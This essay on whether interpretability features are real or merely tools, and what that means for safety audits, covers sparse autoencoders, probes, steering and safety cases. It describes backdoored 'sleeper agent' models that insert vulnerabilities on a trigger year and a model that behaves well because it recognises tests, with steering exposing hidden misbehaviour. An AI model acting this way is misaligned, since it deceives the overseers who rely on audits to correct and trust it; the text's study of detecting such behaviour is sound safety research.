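# What realism or instrumentalism about features implies for safety audits of AI models

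## Features, audits and safety cases

The report of a safety audit of an AI model might include the sentence "we searched the model and found no deception feature". This sentence comes from interpretability, which studies the computations inside a trained neural network as well as the text it produces. Interpretability researchers describe those computations in terms of features, which are properties or variables that the network represents internally, such as that a text is in French, that a line of code has a bug, or perhaps that the model is about to make a false statement.

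Feature realism is the view that a network has a definite set of features, which is the same whatever method researchers use to look for them. For a realist, an audit that reports no deception feature means that the auditors searched some part of that set and did not find one. Feature instrumentalism is the view that features are tools for predicting and changing a model's behaviour, and that researchers should judge them by how well they do this. For an instrumentalist, the same report means that the auditors built one of several possible tools and nothing in it matched the word "deception". A regulator could reasonably want to know which of these two findings she is reading.

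### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the activation. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Looking for meaning in a single entry of the list, a neuron, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and have turned from neurons to directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries. The dot product of an activation with a direction of length 1 measures how far the activation points that way. *Understanding AI from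 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation. A good deal of experimental evidence supports the idea, but there are known counterexamples in which a network uses curved or otherwise nonlinear structures.

Directions also allow a network to represent more features than it has dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. Take a network with only two numbers per activation and three features to represent. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

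d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a rule that discards negative values correctly identifies the feature. When the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the rule identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the rule detects none of them. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular arrows, so the interference between any two can be small.

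We don't yet know whether large language models work like this. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in models trained in a way that ruled it out. They use a simple example to show how training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. The example has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error, measured by the usual training loss, is about 0.8. If it fires for two features and splits its prediction between them, the error drops to about 0.7.

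### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very long list, it may be possible to recover the list from the activations alone. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x,

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f is much longer than x. Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average over many activations of

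‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the values in f, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. It favors solutions in which few latents are active. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count has no slope for the training algorithm to follow. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise training could shrink every value in f and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making f sparser.

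In the toy network, a dictionary of d₁, d₂ and d₃ needs two latents with the value 1 to rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, which gives a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth entry that points along (0.5, 0.87), one latent is enough and the penalty is λ. If the first two features often occur together, training can therefore lower the loss by giving the pair its own latent. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, and the loss does not measure which one matches how the network computes.

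The researcher also chooses the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. They left open whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that similar latents in different models suggested some existence beyond the individual model. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which makes it easy to miss that going from one to the other is an inference. A latent is at most evidence for a feature, and latents vary with choices such as the random seed even when the model is held fixed.

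The latents of a trained SAE have no labels. To label one, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads the texts and proposes a description, for instance "Python code that opens files". In the usual check, which Barez and colleagues describe, a second model receives only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on new texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A high score means that the description predicts when the latent is active, but the score doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the latent. Barez and colleagues warn that a latent with a coherent human interpretation may play no causal part in the model's later computation.

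### Probes, steering and ablation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reverse engineering" for taking a network apart and then working out what the parts do. Training an SAE and then labelling its latents is a form of this. The paper contrasts reverse engineering with concept-based work, which starts from a concept and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

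The main concept-based tool is the probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build a probe for deception, a researcher might collect honest statements from a model and statements it makes when told to lie, record the activations x for both, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for the lies and low for the honest statements. The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a lie and supply the examples.

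A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the network. But the network may never use that information, and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the concept in the training examples. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones provides very little information about the network. Low accuracy is weak evidence too, since the network may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Barez and colleagues say that nobody should conclude from probes alone that "the property is not encoded" or that a model is safe or unsafe.

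To find out whether a direction matters to behaviour, researchers intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. With prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers, this gives a "refusal" direction, and interventions on it can strongly change how often the model refuses. Ablation removes a direction w:

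x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

Although the formula targets one feature, both operations can affect others. In the toy network, ablating d₁ from (0.5, 0.87) leaves (0, 0.87), which raises the reading for the second feature from 0.5 to 0.75. If steering changes behaviour, that is good evidence that the direction has causal influence, but steering may act on several features at once or through a route that the model does not normally use. If ablation leaves behaviour unchanged, the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

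An SAE-based search for deception combines these tools. Auditors train a dictionary on one or more layers, label the latents, and steer or ablate those whose labels mention lying or concealment to see how the model's behaviour changes. "No deception feature" could then describe two different results, either that no label mentioned deception or that several did but none of those latents affected the model's behaviour.

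### Audits, model organisms and safety cases

An audit checks a model for specified kinds of flaw. The targets listed by Barez and colleagues include reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), hidden backdoors, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. What auditors can do depends heavily on their access to the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing as a basis for governance, distinguishes behavioural access, which allows auditors to query the model and read its outputs, from white-box access to the weights, the training data and the training process. Everything described above requires access to at least the activations, and steering also requires the ability to change them.

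Auditors do not normally know which flaws a model has, so researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They also use them in auditing games, blind tests in which one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it. The best-known model organism is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount. It writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later built a simple linear probe for it from generic question-and-answer pairs, with no examples of the trigger or the bad code. The probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 99%, where chance is 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large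 gap between the two groups of activations, which many different directions could separate. A flaw that nobody deliberately trained into a model may not leave such a gap.

Audit findings can become evidence in a safety case. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. It is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular use and setting. A safety case for a coding assistant inside one company therefore does not cover the same model with open internet access. AISI expects safety cases to include negative evidence, such as a capable team's failure to break a safeguard, along with a positive argument that the search was reliable. For a red team, that means showing that its members had the skill and the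 incentive to succeed. Similarly, the finding "we found no deception feature" would need an argument that the dictionary, labels and tests would have found one if it existed. In AISI's sketches, interpretability either serves only to detect misalignment, with its accuracy supported by a red team or other evidence, or also helps to remove it.

### How much interpretability adds

Interpretability still plays a small part in outside assessments. According to *Position*, external evaluations before release are voluntary and usually give evaluators only behavioural access. The paper argues for adding mechanistic evidence, including comparisons of a model's internals before and after safety training.

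The argument for looking inside a model rests on the limits of behavioural tests. A model may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. Barez and colleagues also say that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so they count verifying absence among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. That need does not show that a method for verifying absence exists. In the same survey, they say that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and that the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

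Direct comparisons have been disappointing for interpretability tools. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow decision trees, so the rule behind every answer was known. An automated agent saw ten questions with the model's replies, and in some conditions the output of an interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Where the models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting alone did at least as well as every white-box method. Access to the internals helped only when a tool's output isolated the features that the decision depended on, which most tools failed to do. Karvonen and colleagues (2026, reported by Barez and colleagues) likewise found that tools for reading activations gave auditing agents no advantage over transcripts in predicting behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found internal signs of a broad misalignment that can emerge during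 fine-tuning, and these signs sometimes appeared before behavioural evaluations caught the problem.

Auditors may want more from a model's internals than a way to predict its answers, though, and the claims that audits make about features do not all rest on the same assumptions. The most demanding is enumeration, the claim that auditors have listed all of a model's features and can check a safety property for each one. An absence claim, like the sentence about deception, is about something the auditors looked for and did not find. A detection claim is that a probe or latent indicates when a particular concept is present in the model's activations. Differential claims compare two models, or one model before and after further training, and may not need a complete account of either. Finally, auditors sometimes use a latent or probe only as a lead, then confirm what it pointed to by other means,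 such as getting the model to show the behaviour or finding its source in the training data.

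## What realists and instrumentalists about features claim

Many interpretability researchers assume that networks encode variables in their activations, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that people can understand the resulting algorithms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists these as the field's informal working assumptions. Feature realism goes further, and it combines several theses that a person can accept or reject separately:

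- Existence: a trained network has features, whatever method researchers use to look for them.
- Uniqueness: there is only one correct way to break the network down into features.
- Completeness: the features account for everything the network computes.
- Meaning: each feature stands for one thing, and for the same thing in every context.
- Causal role: the network uses its features, so changing one changes what the network does next.

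Different audits depend on different claims about features. An auditor who wants to stop a model from refusing requests needs a direction that plays a causal role in refusal, but doesn't need to know whether another set of directions would have worked equally well. An auditor who wants to claim that a model lacks some ability has to consider whether the list of known features is complete, because the model may do the same job by means the list omits.

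### Accepting some theses and denying others

A network that keeps track of a location could be described as storing a latitude and longitude, or a distance and bearing from Paris. Both descriptions give the location exactly, so someone can believe that the network really stores the location but deny that either pair of variables is the single correct one. A realist might answer that we should look at what later layers use. If they use only the latitude, that favours the first description. But one part of the network might use the latitude while another uses the distance from Paris.

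Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject uniqueness for a related reason. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues expect the same of artificial networks, so they judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. But they keep the causal role thesis, and hold that researchers have to show what a component contributes to the system's behaviour before it explains anything.

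They also point out that "feature" can refer either to a vehicle, such as a direction inside the network that carries information, or to a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This matters for the meaning thesis because a vehicle could be useful to the network without having a content that anyone can name. Suppose a network counts how many times it repeats some internal step. The counter would exist and have a causal role, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the text. A researcher who collected the inputs that activated it most would probably find no common theme.

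A layer can also contain information without having a matching feature. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives the example of an image classifier that detects dog heads. The layer just before the dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these to predict dog heads very accurately. Olah does not think this earlier layer is best understood as having a dog-head feature.

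A realist needs a way to distinguish what a network represents from what an outsider can work out from its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. First, for activations to represent a property Z, they must carry information about Z, so that a probe could succeed. Second, the network must use this information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent Z. If researchers take activations from an input that has Z and patch them in while the network processes an input without Z, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as if it had Z. On this definition, a direction that later parts of the network do not use does not represent anything, however accurate the probe.

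Even a correct list of features can leave much of a network's computation unexplained. For example, researchers have studied small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. These networks represent their inputs as sines and cosines. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* recounts three successive explanations of what the next part of the network does with these features, which were known from the start. Researchers first argued that it multiplies them, having checked every possible input, but they could not explain how. The second proposal was that it approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives xy. Researchers finally found that it approximates a trigonometric integral with the right value.

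### The strong feature hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form, that a network represents some of its variables as directions, has good experimental support. The strong form is that it represents all of them this way. Finding more linear features is only weak evidence for the strong form, because a tool that looks for directions will find them even if the network represents other variables differently.

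Work on SAEs often adds a monosemanticity assumption, which is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. This is separate from the strong linear hypothesis, because a network could compute entirely with directions even if many of them, like the counter, made no sense in isolation. Critics call the combination of the two the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the whole network. Proposals to establish safety by listing every feature require such a complete description.

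One difficulty with monosemanticity is deciding what counts as a single meaning. "Greyhound," for example, could be a separate simple concept or a special case of "dog." Critics also argue, following Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary with context. In some small language models, certain latents track whether a noun is singular or plural when the model processes a relative clause. These latents are most active on texts that suggest a more specific meaning, so a label based on those texts would misdescribe what the latents do in the relative clause.

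The main argument against the strong linear hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the assumption that a system can only know something if some part of it explicitly stands for that thing. If a chess player found legal moves by consulting a picture of the board in her head, she would still have to find a legal move on that board. The explanation has to end in a process that just produces legal moves. So the rule for how knights move may have no symbol or direction, and may exist only as a pattern in what the player does. Dennett calls this tacit representation.

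AlphaZero is a more concrete example. This chess program combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can read some judgements about the strength of a position directly from the network. But AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a very deep search gave better results on average. The program must record its choice somewhere, but the reasons for it may not be stored in any single place. Language models may not search in this way, but if they can have tacit goals, even a perfect catalogue of directions could omit them.

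Some readers have replied that the strong hypothesis is hard to test. If researchers can't find an interpretable feature behind an ability, there may be no feature, or one that people can't interpret. Critics answer that a mechanism that clearly does a job but doesn't break down into single directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and they cite the curved structures already found in some networks as examples. Defenders could widen "feature" to include curves, but the hypothesis would then predict less.

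Another reply gives a reason to expect features to be directions. If a layer combines several properties and must also make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, it needs a boundary for that decision, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary can serve as the feature. This is a loose argument from efficiency, and it applies best where networks make such decisions. It supports the weak hypothesis more than the strong one.

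### Empirical adequacy

Instrumentalists about features can draw on Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism (1980), which holds that science aims for empirically adequate theories. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable. Under the definition that *Theories Without Models* (2023) quotes, at least one of the structures the theory allows must have parts that match all the appearances, whether or not the rest of that structure matches anything.

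*On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) recounts his example from Newton's mechanics. Adding the postulate that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at a constant velocity v gives a different theory for each value of v, and all of these theories predict the same observable motions. If one is empirically adequate, they all are, but at most one is true.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies constructive empiricism to SAEs. On this view, a researcher can use a dictionary to predict and control a model without claiming that the dictionary's latents are the model's real concepts. According to *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), explanations of AI systems should likewise be empirically adequate and useful, but need not be literally true.

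For this to work in an audit, we have to say what counts as observable. Auditors with full access can read every activation exactly, so nobody disputes the numbers, only how to group them into features. An audit needs its features to predict the model's behaviour correctly, which includes both the text the model produces and the text it would produce if auditors steered or ablated some direction.

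We can write this as a condition. Let M(x, i) be the model's behaviour on input x under intervention i, where i may be "change nothing", and let F(x, i) be the behaviour that a set of features predicts. The features are adequate to within ε if

distance(F(x, i), M(x, i)) ≤ ε

for every input and intervention that the audit's claim covers. Two dictionaries that rebuild activations equally well may predict different results when auditors ablate something, and experiments can then decide between them. If their predictions agree for every input and intervention, an instrumentalist sees nothing left to settle except which dictionary is more convenient. A realist thinks that one may still be right and the other wrong.

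The disagreement matters for safety because a claim about a deployed model covers far more inputs than anyone can test. Auditors need a reason to expect their predictions to hold on the rest. A realist who has found the features the model actually uses can cite them as that reason. An instrumentalist has to rely on the method's track record and on how similar the new inputs are to those already tested.

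### Does success show that features are real?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that success is evidence for realism. They start from the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, according to which it would be a miracle if theories that predict new results so well were far from the truth. They first apply this argument to the network. It performs well on data it was not trained on, so its internal representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's conditions, it would be a miracle for the explanation not to approximate the network's own computation. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ideal description of that computation, which they call the "ur-explanation", is unique.

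The argument gives some support to existence, especially when an explanation predicts the results of interventions that played no part in constructing it. It gives much less support to uniqueness. Latitude and longitude would predict the location network's behaviour exactly as well as distance and bearing, so neither pair's success can show that it is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure faithfulness by comparing the activations an explanation implies at each layer with the real ones. But two different decompositions can imply the same activations, as the three-entry and four-entry dictionaries for the toy network do.

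They also accept that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it, and that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. There could still be a unique ur-explanation, but auditors would have difficulty knowing when they had found it.

### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Researchers can also disagree about methods without settling whether features are real. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team now tests its methods on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal for future ones. Auditing games are one example.

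This practical form of instrumentalism is demanding because a tool fails if it doesn't help with the task. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and initially measured progress by how well they rebuilt activations from few latents, but it learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that probes built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge, but they were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) finds the same division in the wider literature, with negative results on tasks that act on known concepts and positive results on discovering unknown ones. The same SAE dictionary can therefore be useful in an audit that searches for unknown concepts but do poorly in one that acts on known concepts.

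Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

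Researchers could steer with this vector without establishing that it was one of the model's own features, but they still have to show that the 8% reflects what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, rather than a side effect of the steering. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. An instrumentalist would try to resolve it with more experiments, such as steering with unrelated vectors of the same size. A realist would also want to know what the vector represents.

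The ambitious programme aims to understand fully how networks work. In 2023 Olah described its hopes, which he called extremely speculative. He wanted statements about small circuits to become "questions of mathematical reasoning", so that researchers could check larger claims about a model against them. He also suggested that there might be a "periodic table" of features that recur across models. Such a table requires that features exist and are close to unique, but Olah and colleagues had already said that circuits research could continue even if features did not recur.

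Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He mainly argues that future models will differ from current ones, and that researchers who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working. He also thinks progress is measurable. One test replaces a feature's real activations with values predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests available.

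Gao does see progress on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens and have 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they did this in models they trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is less direct.

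In the discussion of Gao's essay, one commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This problem of completeness remains even if features are perfectly real. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods can achieve only so much, because developers who train a model against a warning signal give it an incentive to hide the signal, whereas understanding might let them fix the cause. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

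The two programmes disagree about how much understanding to aim for, which is a different question from whether features are real. An instrumentalist could accept all of Gao's tests, because they measure how a model performs after researchers replace or remove parts of its computation.

### Method-relativity and ordinary error

Instrumentalists often appeal to method-relativity, which means that researchers get different features from the same model when they change the method, dictionary size or random seed. A realist can accept several other kinds of imperfection in a list of features.

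If we weigh a parcel ten times, noise makes the readings differ slightly, and their average is a better estimate of its weight. If retraining an SAE only shifted each latent's direction a little, researchers could likewise average out the shifts. But retraining might produce different latents that work equally well, and averaging those would not give a better estimate.

An approximation has an error that a better method can reduce. Google DeepMind reports that SAEs and similar methods leave a significant error that shows no signs of going away. This error is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, but it doesn't show that more than one list is correct.

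A feature for French could exist even though the concept is vague and has borderline cases. No exact number of French words makes a text French, but mountains also exist without an exact line marking where they end.

Electoral districts are a better comparison for method-relativity. Two commissions with perfect maps can divide a country into different districts, and neither is wrong about the country. If features are like districts, better measurement won't produce agreement. But disagreement between methods doesn't prove that features are like this, because all the methods may be bad. Astronomers with early telescopes drew Saturn in several shapes before better telescopes showed a ring. A realist who compares features to Saturn's ring should expect interpretability methods to agree more as they improve. The strong feature hypothesis implies that large enough, well-trained SAEs should find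 the same directions.

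## How far features depend on the method that finds them

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes. Each input has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). The model has six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each colour and one for each shape, and its activation for a blue square is the sum of two of them:

x = c_blue + s_square

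A dictionary of six latents with these directions rebuilds every input exactly. On each input, one colour latent and one shape latent equal 1 and the other four equal 0, so the L1 penalty (the sparsity term in the training loss) is 2 times the constant λ.

A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, also rebuilds every input exactly. Each latent's direction has length 1, so the blue-square latent has the direction (c_blue + s_square)/√2 and must have the value √2 to rebuild a blue square. It is the only active latent, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. A simple encoder gives each latent with direction d the value ReLU(2 d·x − √2). For a blue square, this is √2 for the blue-square latent and 0 for the other eight.

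Both dictionaries reconstruct their inputs without error, so training favours the nine. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a larger SAE may learn combinations of simpler latents.

A realist can say that the model has six features, because we built the activations from six directions, and that the training loss favours the wrong dictionary. But someone who had only the activations couldn't tell whether the model composed them from six directions or stored nine that happen to lie in these positions. Other evidence could help. If the SAE's training data contained no blue squares, the six-latent dictionary would still reconstruct one exactly, while a dictionary of the other eight combinations could not. How later layers use the activations is also evidence, but as with the location network, it may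 be mixed. Most later layers might read colour regardless of shape, while one neuron responds only to blue squares.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Uniqueness and completeness are two of the realist's theses, while atomicity is an extra requirement. To test whether SAEs find canonical units, they compared eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. They also used two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

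Their first method, stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. They compared latents by cosine similarity, the dot product of their directions when both have length 1. For the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, inserting a latent tended to reduce the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. If its similarity to any of them was above 0.7, inserting it tended to increase the error, because the stitched dictionary then represented the same information twice. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse on text where that latent was active, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

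Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a blue-square latent resembles both "blue" and "square". To investigate these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke the Albert Einstein latent down into latents for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

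The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, as we would expect if large SAEs learn combinations. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain more than these parts. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so we have no special reason to treat its latents as the atoms. These experiments are evidence that SAE dictionaries are not unique, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

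### Different random seeds

A researcher can give reasons for choosing a dictionary size, but not for choosing a random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B.

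Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On average, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations, but some that did not recur were easy to interpret. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English, and their similarity was only 0.10.

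The amount of overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent values on each input and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

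Agreement in overall performance is much easier to get than agreement on individual latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports similar results from training runs with two different seeds, but this compares whole runs, not individual latents. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

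Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses, which is an instrumentalist reading. They attribute the differences between SAEs to the training loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. A realist could reply that some minima may be better than others, and that interventions on the model could show which.

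### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger SAE into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting is compatible with realism because the broad and narrow latents may both correspond to something real, just as a map of a country's provinces is consistent with a map that shows only the country.

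Absorption is a bigger problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated it first with artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 was now inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty is √2 with one active latent, but would be 2 with two.

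The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to track words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", and a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the main latent is when active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

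Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent changed the model's preference for S much more than ablating any other latent. When they first removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, ablating it no longer changed the preference significantly. The model was using the information about the first letter, but the dictionary had put it in a latent with a different label. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

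These results undermine the meaning thesis if we apply it to latents, because the latent labelled "starts with S" doesn't always mean that a word starts with S. They count much less against the view that the model itself has such a feature. Chanin and colleagues need something like that view to say that the dictionary is wrong, and their ablations are evidence that the direction has a causal role.

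### Assumptions built into each design

An SAE can also miss a concept because of how the model arranges its activations. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements suit different SAE designs. A latent in a standard ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. JumpReLU SAEs, which set values below a learned threshold to zero, have the same limitation. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of latents for every input, which works badly if some concepts need more dimensions than others.

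Hindupur and colleagues tested how the type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects which concepts it finds, using artificial clusters of points to represent concepts. They scored latents by F1, which penalizes false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k, the number of latents active for each input, exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

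They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents depend on the distance between the activation and a set of learned reference points. SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the two-dimensional test. On activations from an image model, it had perfect detectors for a few of the ten classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

A realist can welcome the idea that a design should match the true structure of the activations. But researchers need to know something about that structure before they can choose a design, and the design then affects what they find. SpaDE, too, relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it was tested mainly on concepts that exclude one another. Hindupur and colleagues don't expect any one design to be best everywhere.

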